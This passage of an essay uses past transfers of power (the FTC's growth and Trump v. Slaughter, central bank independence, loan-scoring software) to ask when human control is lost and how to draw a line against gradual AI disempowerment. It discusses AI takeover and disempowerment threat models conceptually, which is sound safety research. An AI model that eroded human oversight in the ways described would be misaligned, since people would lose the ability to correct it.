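# When Was Control Lost? Past Transfers of Power to Agencies, Markets and Algorithms, and What They Imply for Drawing a Line with AI

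## What it means to say when control was lost

Delegation means giving another person, body or system the power to make a decision while keeping some right to take that power back. Legislatures have delegated rule-making to regulatory agencies and interest-rate decisions to central banks. Governments have let markets set some prices that governments once set, and banks, stock exchanges and welfare offices have handed a growing number of decisions to software. Most of these transfers happened in small steps, and people still argue about whether and when the accountable people who began them lost control.

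Artificial intelligence (AI) has given that argument practical importance. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over economies, states and culture "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities", through many small shifts in which AI replaces human work and judgement. If they are right, nobody knows at which shift to apply a rule against losing control. Such a rule needs a line, meaning a stated condition at which delegation must stop, or at which someone must review or reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues do not offer one, and they list the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" among the open research questions.

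Past delegations can help here because historians can ask whether anyone at the time could have identified the step that mattered. But two people who agree on every fact about a transfer can still date the loss of control ten years apart if they mean different things by control, so we need to set out those meanings before dating any loss.

### Formal control and effective control

At an invented bank, software scores every loan application and proposes approving or refusing it, and loan officers check the proposals. The rulebook lets an officer overturn any of them. This gives the officers *formal control*, the legal right to make a decision or to overrule whoever makes it. *Effective control* is the practical ability to change what an institution or system does. The officers would have it if they could, in practice, make loan decisions differ from the software's proposals.

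*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one person can keep the right to decide while another effectively makes the decisions. A principal has the right to decide, and an agent investigates possible projects and recommends one. The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. An uninformed one approves whatever the agent recommends, since a blind choice would probably be worse. The agent therefore gets his way in a share (1 − E) × e of cases, although she could overrule him in all of them. If e is 0.9 and the principal is informed 80% of the time, the agent effectively decides 18% of cases. If her workload grows until she is informed only 20% of the time, he decides 72%, even though the contract has not changed. In the model, urgent deadlines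 also lead to this kind of rubber-stamping.

How much the principal loses depends on how far the agent's wishes match hers. If his favourite project would bring her nearly as much profit as her own, she loses almost nothing by not investigating the projects herself. She also gains, because an agent who expects to get his way works harder at finding good projects. A sensible principal may therefore choose to give up some effective control, so the date when she lost it is not necessarily the date when anything went wrong.

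*Oversight* means checking what a delegate does, with the power to correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into monitoring and intervening, where intervening can mean overriding an output, halting the process or having the system retrained, among other things. An overseer needs enough understanding to notice that something is wrong and enough causal power to do something about it. The paper warns that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people the responsibility without the power. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the roles people play in automated systems, makes the same point about law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people effectively oversee high-risk systems, and someone who signs every output without judging it provides no meaningful oversight. An overseer also doesn't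 have to review every decision, provided that she is prepared and placed to step in when it matters, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of oversight.

An *override* is a use of formal control to set aside the delegate's decision. Overrides tend to leave records, which makes them an attractive way to date a change, but their absence is ambiguous. Ten years without one can mean that the superior has given up, or that the delegate follows the superior's wishes to avoid being overridden.

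The *point of no return* is the time after which those who gave up a power can no longer recover it without sacrificing more than they could bear. This is the hardest of the five to observe. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 about the slow erosion of human potential that early choices may settle whether "we will go down a track that inevitably leads to this outcome". If so, the point of no return can pass while control still looks intact by every visible sign. It also depends on what people are willing to sacrifice, and in a crisis they may accept sacrifices that nobody would have considered a year earlier.

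Formal control, oversight, the use of overrides and the ability to take control back can end at different times, and in more than one order. The bank may never change its rulebook, in which case formal control lasts as long as the bank does. Oversight might fade in the second year, when officers start to skim, and the officers might override the software for the last time in the fourth. The point of no return might have passed in the first year, when the bank closed its training course and the only people who could teach the job left. Formal control might also end first, if the directors remove the officers' right to override from the rulebook but the software team keeps phoning the officers and following their advice. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a political version of the first pattern, in which politicians still pass the laws but rely on AI for advice on what to pass, how to draft it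 and what the existing law is.

### Control by whom, over what

Most writing on AI uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that this literature rarely explains what control is in the first place. Their own definition starts from what people want. Control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals must not be a foregone conclusion. (Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it.)

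On this account, control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to cope with whatever happens in their surroundings. A heater too weak for a blizzard does not control the temperature of a room, and neither does a strong one whose thermostat takes a reading once a year. Finally, the goals of subordinates have to fit the goals above them.

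Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it depends on who holds it and at what level. The bank's officers may have lost control over individual loans while the directors, who want a low rate of default, have more control than ever over that rate. A branch manager who wanted to lend to local farmers has lost control over whether to do so. These people can disagree about whether control was lost without any of them being mistaken about the facts. Somebody can also lose control without anybody else gaining it, as when a court receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can handle.

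The definition requires that a principal be able to *change* her goals. This mostly prevents it from counting her as in control when her delegate merely happens to want the same things. Such a delegate reliably gives her what she wants, even if she could never replace him, and he behaves just as an obedient one would until she changes her mind. Disagreements between principal and delegate are therefore good evidence of whether she is in control, while long periods of agreement are poor evidence.

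*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) adds distinctions that cut across these. It separates power *over* someone, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, from power *to* act, which includes the capacity to build a good life. Bales calls the loss of power *to* incapacitation. He calls humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation disenfranchisement, which is also a matter of degree. Either loss can occur without the other. For example, a society might lose its say over where it is going while daily life gets more comfortable. Bales also notes that one party can hold power over another without ever using it. The loss of control could therefore be dated to when the delegate became able to dictate or to when it first did.

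### The paradox of the heap

When control comes in degrees and is lost in small steps, asking which step ended it is a version of the *sorites* paradox. The paradox is named after the Greek word for a heap, and philosophers usually credit it to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. The argument is that one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that is not a heap into one, so a million grains are not a heap.

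The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a sorites argument. The cases must form a series ordered along the relevant dimension, neighbouring cases must hardly differ, and the word in question must be true of the first case and false of the last. Delegation in small steps meets these conditions. Officers who review 100% of files are in control. If officers who review n% are in control, so are officers who review one percentage point less. Applying that rule a hundred times leads to the conclusion that officers who review nothing are in control. The same reasoning in reverse starts with officers who review nothing and are not in control, and leads to the conclusion that officers who review every file are not in control either.

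Another version of the paradox seems to show that there must be a line. If reviewing 100% of decisions counts as control and reviewing 0% does not, then logically some percentage must count while the one a point below it does not. Yet no competent speaker could defend any particular figure. The encyclopedia also quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on two similar everyday cases, the dieter for whom one chocolate makes no difference and the unwelcome task that can always wait until tomorrow. These are closer to delegation than the heap is, because someone acts on the reasoning day after day.

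Philosophers have answered in many ways, and three of the answers bear on dating a loss of control.

**An unknown sharp boundary.** Timothy Williamson and others hold that vague words have exact boundaries, somehow fixed by the overall pattern of their use, but that people cannot find out where those boundaries lie. On this view, there was a last month of control, but nobody can know which month it was. Even the view's defenders grant that it is hard to believe. On Williamson's account, a person can know that a word applies to her case only if it also applies to very similar cases. Anyone who wants to *know* that she is still in control therefore has to stop some way short of the boundary.

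Supervaluationists hold that usage leaves a range of places where one could properly draw the line. A sentence is true if it is true wherever in that range the line is drawn, and false if it is false wherever the line is drawn. "Control ended in some month" is then true, even though it isn't true of any particular month that control ended then. Critics find it strange that the sentence can be true when no particular month makes it true.

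A third view appeals to **degrees of truth**. "The officers are in control" slides from fully true to fully false as the reviews decline. Each step of the paradox is very nearly true, and the small shortfalls add up. One objection is that nothing seems to justify assigning a degree of truth of 0.62 instead of 0.6. Another is that many words, plainly including "control", depend on several dimensions at once. If two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, for example, there may be no answer as to which is redder.

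None of these views yields a date, but they all leave the clear cases intact. People often mistake the lack of a date for a lack of clear cases. Officers who read every file and overturn a fifth of the proposals are in control of lending, while officers who have not opened a file in a year are not. There are borderline cases in between, where it is unclear whether "in control" applies. A historian who cannot name the month may still be able to say "not before March, and certainly by December". That is enough for most purposes, so long as nobody treats March and December as exact, since the edges of the borderline region are also blurred.

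Legislators deal with vague boundaries by stipulating where the line falls. A person either can vote or can't, so legislators pick a voting age, such as 18, even though 17 or 19 would have served as well. This is a *stipulated line*. It isn't based on a discovery about when people mature, and some 16-year-olds would vote more thoughtfully than some adults. But everyone knows in advance where the line is, and nobody has to argue their own case before an official who may have a stake in the answer. A stipulated line still has to fall somewhere between the clear cases, so a voting age of 4 or 40 would be absurd.

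A stipulated line can also drift. If 17 would have served as well as 18, the next legislature can reasonably move the line a little, and so can the one after that. Repeated amendments then bring back the problem of the heap, unless something makes the line hard to move. A stipulated line also needs something to count, and control is harder to count than birthdays, as a few numbers from the bank will show.

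### The bank again, with numbers

Suppose the officers review every file at first, and the share they review drops by 2 percentage points a month. They initially overturn 20% of the files they review, and that rate drops by half a percentage point a month. The share of all loan outcomes that people change is the share reviewed multiplied by the share of those overturned.

| Month | Files reviewed | Overturned, of those reviewed | Outcomes changed, of all files |
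|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 13 | 74% | 13.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| 25 | 50% | 7.5% | 3.75% |
| 40 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

If control is lost when its measure has halved, the bank's officers lose it in month 25 by the share of files reviewed, in month 20 by the overturn rate, and in about month 13 by the share of all outcomes changed by people. That last share after t months is (1 − 0.02t) × (0.20 − 0.005t), which reaches half its starting value when t² − 90t + 1000 = 0. A bank that had promised to call a halt when reviews fell by half would keep its promise by stopping in month 25, but by then people would be changing less than a fifth as many outcomes as at the start.

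Halving is a chosen threshold. If control instead counts as lost when a measure falls to a quarter of its starting value, the dates become roughly month 22 for outcomes, month 30 for overturns and month 37 or 38 for reviews. No month stands out either. The largest monthly drop in the share of outcomes changed, from 20% to 19.1%, comes in the first month, when nobody would think of raising an alarm. From month 40 until reviews stop in month 50, the officers still read files but change nothing. The table gives no date for the loss of formal control, because the rulebook never changed.

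A falling overturn rate may also mean that the software is making fewer mistakes, not that officers are giving in to it. The bank could find out which by mixing in files with known errors and counting how many the officers catch. The review column is open to challenge too, because on the account in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, officers who carefully read only the riskiest tenth of files might be better overseers than officers who skim everything. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which would add another column and very possibly another date for the loss of control.

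### Four questions for any transfer

An account of what power moved, and by which steps, has to say whose power it was, over which goal, and how much of it they had to begin with. Chin and colleagues mention writers who respond to claims about losing control by saying that people never had it. That may be close to true for some institutions, and overestimating the control people started with would also overstate the loss.

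*Which lines did people propose at the time, and did they hold?* Lines that participants proposed before they knew the outcome are a fairer test of whether anyone can draw one in advance. With hindsight, it is easy to draw the line at the step that later became notorious. It also matters whether people broke a failed line outright or shifted it a little at a time.

*Could people at the time have dated the loss, or only historians?* People at the time cannot see which steps are still to come, while historians know the ending and may read it back into the early steps. A range of years counts as an answer. But if only historians can supply it, a line drawn there would not have helped the people who needed one.

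*What happened when someone tried to take the power back?* Until someone tries, formal control is untested and we can only guess at the point of no return. A successful attempt shows that the point had not yet passed, at least for people willing to make the sacrifices required. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because recovery may have become impossible or those who tried may have given up at the first sacrifice.

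## American regulatory agencies, 1887 to 2026

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, but agencies now issue far more binding rules each year than Congress passes laws. Congress gave this work to agencies one statute at a time, starting with railway regulation in 1887, and many of those statutes also stopped the President from dismissing an agency's leaders at will. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court justices were still arguing about how far this transfer had gone, and when. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception. The FTC's history is long enough to show the transfer step by step.

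### How the power moved

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railway charges to be "reasonable and just". Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to apply that phrase, and the President could remove its five members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Act did not make clear how much power Congress had given the ICC. The commissioners believed they could set rates, but the Supreme Court decided in 1897 that they could only condemn existing ones, and Congress had to pass another statute in 1906 to let them fix a maximum. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who later became Attorney General, advised a railway president in 1892 to leave the ICC alone, because he expected such a body to come round to the railways' view as it aged.

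Congress created the FTC in 1914 with the same protection against removal, and told it to prevent "unfair methods of competition". Legislators had considered listing the forbidden practices, but decided that businesses would invent new ones faster than Congress could ban them, so five commissioners decided what was unfair. They could order a firm to stop, but needed a court to enforce the order. Their powers grew over six decades before Congress moved to limit them.

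| Year | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Ban extended to unfair or deceptive acts, with fines for breaking a final order | Congress |
| Early 1960s | Rules for whole industries, in addition to orders against single firms | The FTC |
| 1973 | Power to write binding rules confirmed | A federal appeals court |
| 1973 | Power to ask courts for injunctions | Congress |
| 1975 | Rules on unfair or deceptive acts confirmed, with extra hearings and with fines for knowing breaches | Congress |
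| 1980 | Proposed rule on advertising to children blocked, and a congressional veto added for new rules | Congress |

Moving from orders against one firm to rules for an industry was arguably the largest of these steps. The FTC took it alone, and Congress confirmed it more than ten years later. Even after that, lawyers were still disputing in 2024 what power Congress had handed to the FTC in 1914. That year the FTC tried to ban nearly all noncompete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a rival. A federal judge in Texas set the ban aside, ruling that Congress had never authorised the FTC to write binding rules about unfair methods of competition.

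President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal created many new agencies in the 1930s. By 1937 a committee he had appointed counted a dozen outside his control and called them a "headless 'fourth branch' of the Government". Congress responded with rules of procedure. Roosevelt vetoed a strict version in 1940, but a milder one, the Administrative Procedure Act, passed in 1946 without recorded opposition. The Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and explain its final decision. Courts can strike down a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Act governs how agencies use delegated power but does not limit how much power Congress can delegate.

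The German sociologist Max Weber gave a general reason to expect politicians to lose power to officials. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing experts. The officials do the work every day, keep the files, and use official secrecy to guard what they know. Weber thought it made little difference whether the master was a parliament, an elected president or a king. Any of them would be in the position of Aghion and Tirole's poorly informed principal.

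Weber thought the power of officials had limits. He held that businessmen know more than officials about their own line of business, and elsewhere he recommended parliamentary inquiries to break official secrecy. He also observed that a bureaucracy, once built, is easily made to work for anyone who gains control of it.

### Lines against delegating too much

American judges had set a limit on delegation before the New Deal began. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), an importer of barium dioxide challenged the President's decision to raise the duty from four cents a pound to six. The President had acted under a statute that required him to equalise the costs of production at home and abroad. The Supreme Court upheld the statute and held that Congress may delegate power only if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the delegate to follow. The Court did not specify how much guidance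 is enough.

The Supreme Court enforced the limit on how much power Congress can delegate twice, both times in 1935. In *Panama Refining*, eight of the nine justices struck down a provision that let the President ban shipments of oil produced beyond state quotas, because Congress had given him no guidance on when to do so. In *Schechter*, a case about Brooklyn poultry dealers, all nine struck down a law that let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries. Even Justice Cardozo, who had dissented in *Panama Refining*, called this "delegation running riot".

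"Fair competition" is hardly vaguer than the FTC's "unfair methods of competition", so the justices in *Schechter* had to explain why the FTC was different. They pointed to its procedure, in which the Commission judged particular firms on evidence after a hearing and the courts could review its decisions. The FTC later moved away from that procedure when it began to write rules for whole industries, but nobody applied the *Schechter* distinction to these rules.

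Over the next ninety years the Court never struck down a federal statute for giving a public agency too much power to make rules. It accepted mandates to license broadcasters in the "public interest" and to fix prices that were "generally fair and equitable". Much as in the paradox of the heap, each accepted phrase made the next one easier to defend, because the Court follows precedent and lawyers only had to show that the new phrase was about as clear as one the Court had already allowed.

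In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the challengers asked the Supreme Court to replace a vague limit on delegation with a precise one. The Federal Communications Commission charges telecoms companies to subsidise service for poor and rural users, and Congress had set no ceiling on the total. The challengers argued that Congress must name a figure when it lets an agency raise money. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Justice Kagan pointed out that under such a rule an absurdly high ceiling would pass, while a statute with real limits expressed in words would fail. Her objection is a good one, though it applies more to badly chosen numbers than to numerical limits in general. The intelligible-principle test therefore survives, but the Court has used it to strike down statutes only in 1935.

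### The veto and the reading of statutes

From 1932, Congress also wrote clauses into statutes that let both houses, one house or sometimes a committee cancel an official's action without the President's signature. Nearly 300 of these clauses, known as legislative vetoes, had accumulated by the early 1980s. They let Congress delegate its power in broad terms and still overrule the results it disliked.

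Congress used the legislative veto against agencies including the FTC. In 1982, after heavy lobbying by used-car dealers, both houses vetoed an FTC rule requiring the dealers to tell buyers about known defects. The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto a year later in *INS v. Chadha*. An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives had vetoed the suspension. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the President. Justice White warned in dissent that Congress would now have to write hopelessly detailed statutes or give up its say over the results.

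Congress kept enacting legislative vetoes after *Chadha* ruled them unconstitutional. Louis Fisher of the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, counted more than 400 new ones in the two decades after the ruling. Agencies often complied with them because a committee could still cut their budgets, even if a court would not enforce its veto. Congress also got much of what it wanted on the used-car rule. A court revived the rule after *Chadha*, but the FTC then issued a version without the duty to disclose known defects.

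*Chevron* (1984) concerned who decides what an unclear statute means. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to treat a whole factory as a single source of pollution, so that the factory could offset emissions from a new boiler with cuts elsewhere on the site. The statute did not settle whether the agency could do this. The Supreme Court held that judges must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they prefer another. The rule mattered in many ordinary cases. Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) examined more than 1,500 agency interpretations in the federal appeals courts between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 77% of the time when judges applied *Chevron* and about 39% when judges decided afresh. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the two groups of cases.

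*Chevron* (1984) moved the power to interpret unclear statutes from courts to agencies, but hardly anybody saw it as a turning point at the time. Thomas Merrill, a law professor who studied the justices' papers, called it an accidental landmark because the justices seem to have thought they were restating existing law. The Court overruled it in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges must again decide for themselves what a statute means, though Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency. Congress could have recovered the power it lost to agencies at any time by writing clearer laws.

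### Whether Congress lost control

A legislature that delegates may still get the decisions it wants and give up only the work of making them. So Congress may have kept its power, even though the nondelegation cases make it look as though it gave that power away and no one stopped it. Political scientists tested this possibility on the FTC.

In the late 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed rules for one industry after another, including a ban on television advertising to young children, and in 1979 and 1980 Congress turned against it. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran proposed that the reversal came from turnover in Congress, whereas many observers thought Congress had finally noticed a runaway agency. The senators on the subcommittee that oversaw the FTC had favoured activism through most of the 1970s, but by 1979 the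 leading activists had left and their successors disliked what the agency was still doing.

Weingast and Moran tested the idea by comparing the mix of cases the FTC pursued in the 1960s and 1970s with the views of the senators on that subcommittee. They measured those views with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives to members' voting records. When these scores shifted, the FTC's choice of cases shifted with them, and the agency also responded to its budget. Weingast and Moran argued that the scarcity of hearings and punishments did not show who was in charge, since an agency that anticipates what its overseers want seldom needs correcting.

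Congress still needs some way of learning when an agency strays. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two, in a theoretical argument without a statistical test. With police patrols, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work for violations. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine agency decisions and complain. Patrols use up legislators' time on decisions that bother no voter, while alarms bring them only the cases somebody cares about and let them take credit for helping. Congress may therefore appear to neglect oversight because it prefers alarms.

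This is a partial answer to Weber. If businessmen know their trade better than the officials do, a politician can listen to them instead of becoming an expert herself. The used-car dealers acted as an alarm of this kind. But used-car buyers had no comparable organisation, and an alarm system works badly for people who don't know that an agency has harmed them. It may keep the agency responsive to Congress but also make Congress depend on whoever complains loudest.

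Terry Moe's *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987) criticises Weingast and Moran's statistical evidence, mainly for leaving out most of the other people who influence an agency. The President chooses commissioners and names the chair, courts reverse decisions, and the agency's staff has its own aims. Moe traced the FTC's activism largely to reforms under President Nixon, whose appointees rebuilt the agency after outside critics condemned it in 1969. If a pro-consumer public mood moved the senators, the President and the commissioners together, the subcommittee's scores would track the FTC's cases even if the subcommittee controlled nothing.

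Moe's objection refutes the claim that the subcommittee was dominant, but it doesn't show that Congress had lost control. Congress blocked the advertising rule in 1980 and let the FTC's funding lapse briefly during the dispute. It also took powers away from other agencies. It deregulated air fares in 1978 and closed the board that had set them, and at the end of 1995 it abolished the ICC, where the transfer of power had begun. Congress evidently kept enough effective control over the FTC to stop decisions that angered organised constituents. Its control over everything else the agency did is much less certain, and no study of a few categories of cases could establish it.

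### Humphrey's Executor and its end

Congress could delegate rule-making power without giving it to the President as long as he could not fire the people who held it. Roosevelt tested that protection in 1933 when he dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner and former Republican congressman who had called the agency "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". Roosevelt cited none of the statutory grounds for removal. He had reason to expect the courts to uphold the dismissal, because in *Myers* (1926) the Supreme Court had confirmed the President's power to dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, in language broad enough to cover most of the executive branch. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

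In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), decided on the same day as *Schechter*, all nine justices ruled for Humphrey's estate. They reasoned that an FTC commissioner, unlike a postmaster, exercised "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" power to aid Congress and the courts, so Congress could protect him from removal. This limit did bind Presidents, and Congress relied on it to create dozens of agencies over the next ninety years.

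In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the FTC, saying their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in September while it considered the case. On 29 June 2026 it ruled for Trump by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency executes the law when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in the government's name, and that the President must be able to remove anyone who exercises his power. The majority overruled whatever, if anything, remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld limits on the President's power to fire FTC commissioners.

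NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* reported that government lawyers had argued the modern FTC was very different from the 1935 one. None of the three opinions gives a date for such a change. Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court majority that the FTC had "accumulated vast rulemaking, enforcement, and adjudicatory powers" since 1914, under more than 80 statutes. But he didn't need to say when it acquired too many of them, because he also held that its powers were executive in 1935. He instead dated changes in the Court's own thinking. The justices treated lawsuits on the government's behalf as executive in 1976 and rulemaking as executive in 1983, and in 1988 they conceded that the FTC of 1935 had been executive to some degree.

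Justice Sotomayor, for the three dissenters, denied that the FTC had fundamentally changed since 1935. It could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions then, she wrote, and its later powers were "changes at the margins". If some of those powers went too far, she argued, the Court could remove them and leave the commissioners' protection from being fired in place. For her the important date was 1887, when Congress and the President began to agree that independent commissions were lawful. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority and also wrote separately, placed the turning point in 1935. Before *Humphrey's Executor*, he argued, Congress knew that delegating power to an agency would strengthen the President, and afterwards it could delegate without doing so. He admitted that Congress might have delegated as much anyway, since it also gave wide powers to agencies whose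 heads the President could always fire.

"Accumulated" describes the FTC's record better than "at the margins". Fines, injunctions and generally binding rules were all either added after 1935 or unused until then, and together they let the Commission do far more than order one firm to stop. Sotomayor is right, though, that the core of the FTC's job was there from the start. One could defend 1914, 1938 or 1975 as the year it became a different kind of body, but Roberts's reasoning would lead to the same outcome in the case with any of those dates.

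The dispute over dates rests on a disagreement about whether a transfer of power becomes legitimate by lasting. Sotomayor gave great weight to the 140 years in which Congresses and Presidents had accepted independent commissions, with few objections after Roosevelt's. Roberts compared this to adverse possession, the rule by which someone who occupies land for long enough comes to own it, and said that no branch could acquire another's power that way. He cited *Chadha*, in which the Court struck down the legislative veto despite fifty years of use. On his view, a body that gained power through slow, accepted steps can still have it taken back long after everyone has stopped contesting it.

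### Who got the power

Congress had delegated to the FTC the power to make competition and consumer rules, and the ruling gave control of that power to the President rather than returning it to Congress. The President can now direct how the FTC uses it by firing commissioners who disagree. In Gorsuch's words, the agencies' powers have "been reassigned to the President". Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Trump describing the decision as "greatly increasing Presidential Power".

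Congress may well have lost influence on the same day. Roberts quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, observed that insulating an agency from the President tends to increase Congress's authority over it. On this point the Supreme Court majority seems to agree with Weingast and Moran, who thought the FTC responded closely to its congressional overseers. Those overseers now compete with a President who can dismiss the commissioners. The outcome also fits Weber's remark that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it, since the FTC's staff, files and statutory powers have not changed.

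Gorsuch described the effect as a ratchet, because Congress can give powers away more easily than it can take them back. Delegating a power takes simple majorities, or 218 votes in a full House and 51 in a full Senate, and the President's signature. If the President vetoes a bill to reclaim the power, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes. Presidents had less reason to veto such a bill while the powers belonged to commissioners they couldn't fire. Presidents have sometimes signed these bills, as Jimmy Carter did to deregulate air fares and Bill Clinton did to abolish the ICC. Congress can therefore still recover its powers, but the ruling has made that harder.

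The FTC formally lost its independence when the Court ruled on 29 June 2026, but it had lost it in practice earlier. By the time of the ruling, Trump had dismissed dozens of protected officials, members of at least eight agencies had sued, and the justices had let the leading dismissals stand while the lawsuits continued. In the autumn of 2025, independent commissioners still had a statute and a 90-year-old precedent on their side, but they could see that neither would keep them in office. The FTC had only two of its five commissioners left when the Court ruled.

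The ruling's reach beyond the FTC was unsettled in the days that followed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), dated three days after the decision, describes similar protections at dozens of agencies as "on precarious legal footing". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve kept its protection in a separate decision the same day as the ruling. In *Slaughter*, the justices left open whether the ruling applies to specialist courts such as the Tax Court, and did not address lower-ranking officers. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that she was struck that the majority made no exception for civil servants, many of whom the law protects from arbitrary dismissal.

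Congress can still respond without reclaiming the powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress could also require a quorum, so that a commission with too many empty seats cannot act, or require a supermajority of commissioners for major decisions. A supermajority rule would give the minority party's commissioners a say only while they held seats, and the President can now dismiss them. Quorum rules are harder to evade, but they restrain the President by stopping the agency from working.

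## Independent central banks

A central bank issues a country's money and steers its short-term interest rates. For much of the twentieth century, finance ministers either set those rates or expected the central bank to follow their wishes. By the end of the 1990s, many governments had handed the decision to officials they could not easily overrule. This power often moved on a known date, whereas the FTC's powers grew over decades, so central banks should be among the easiest cases in which to date a loss of political control.

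### Three dated transfers

In 1942 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, agreed to keep government borrowing cheap during the war. It held the yield on the longest Treasury bonds at about 2.5% by buying whatever investors wanted to sell at that price. Since it paid with newly created money, it could not also control the money supply. The Treasury wanted to keep the ceiling on yields after the war. But prices jumped when the Korean War began in 1950, and Fed officials wanted to drop the ceiling. President Truman called the Fed's policy committee to the White House in January 1951, and his administration then announced that the committee had promised to go on supporting the bonds. Marriner Eccles, one of the Fed's governors, gave reporters the Fed's record of the meeting, which contained no such promise. On 4 March the Treasury and the Fed announced that they had "reached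 full accord".

Congress passed no law to bring about this Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord. The Fed already had formal control of its bond purchases, and the Accord gave it effective control, though not permanently. Truman chose the Treasury's negotiator, William McChesney Martin, as the next chairman, and reportedly called him a traitor when they met years later. At his Texas ranch in 1965, President Johnson berated Martin over a rate rise, and President Nixon pressed Martin's successor, Arthur Burns, for easy money before the 1972 election. Historians know the exact day the Accord was announced, but they disagree about how independent the Fed was before it changed its methods in October 1979.

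New Zealand transferred power to its central bank through the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989. Under the Act, the finance minister and the bank's governor signed a public agreement on an inflation target. The governor then decided how to meet it, and could lose his job for failing. The first agreement, in March 1990, required inflation of 0–2% by the end of 1992. A new government put the deadline back a year, and later agreements changed the range to 0–3% in 1996 and 1–3% in 2002. Stipulated lines are prone to this kind of drift, but ministers had to publish every change, so voters could see each one.

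In Britain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who runs the Treasury, used to set interest rates after a monthly meeting with the Governor of the Bank of England. Gordon Brown, the new Chancellor, gave up that power on 6 May 1997, five days after his party won an election. The party had not clearly promised the change beforehand. A nine-member Monetary Policy Committee began setting rates in June, and the Bank of England Act 1998 put the arrangement into law a year later.

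### Choosing the goal and choosing the instrument

Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), distinguish two kinds of independence. A central bank with *goal independence* chooses what to aim for, such as 2% inflation. One with *instrument independence* chooses how to pursue its goal, normally by changing interest rates. Debelle and Fischer recommended instrument independence without goal independence, so that elected politicians would still set the goals.

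The British arrangement follows this closely. The 1998 Act requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. The Treasury defines price stability in a letter at least once a year. The American division is less clear. Since 1977 Congress has required the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but it has never set numerical targets or said what to do when the aims conflict. The Fed chose its own 2% inflation target in 2012. The European Central Bank also chose the number that defines its treaty goal of price stability, and politicians could change the treaty only if every member state agreed.

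A minister who sets only the goal may still object strongly to the interest rate the Bank chooses to reach it. For such cases, section 19 of the 1998 Act gives the Treasury a reserve power to direct the Bank on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The Treasury must consult the Governor first. The order lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and even then it lasts no longer than three months. The Treasury is not known to have used the power, even in the banking crisis of 2008 or the pandemic. New Zealand's Act also let ministers substitute a different objective by public order for up to a year at a time, and they are not known to have done so either.

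### Why a government would tie its own hands

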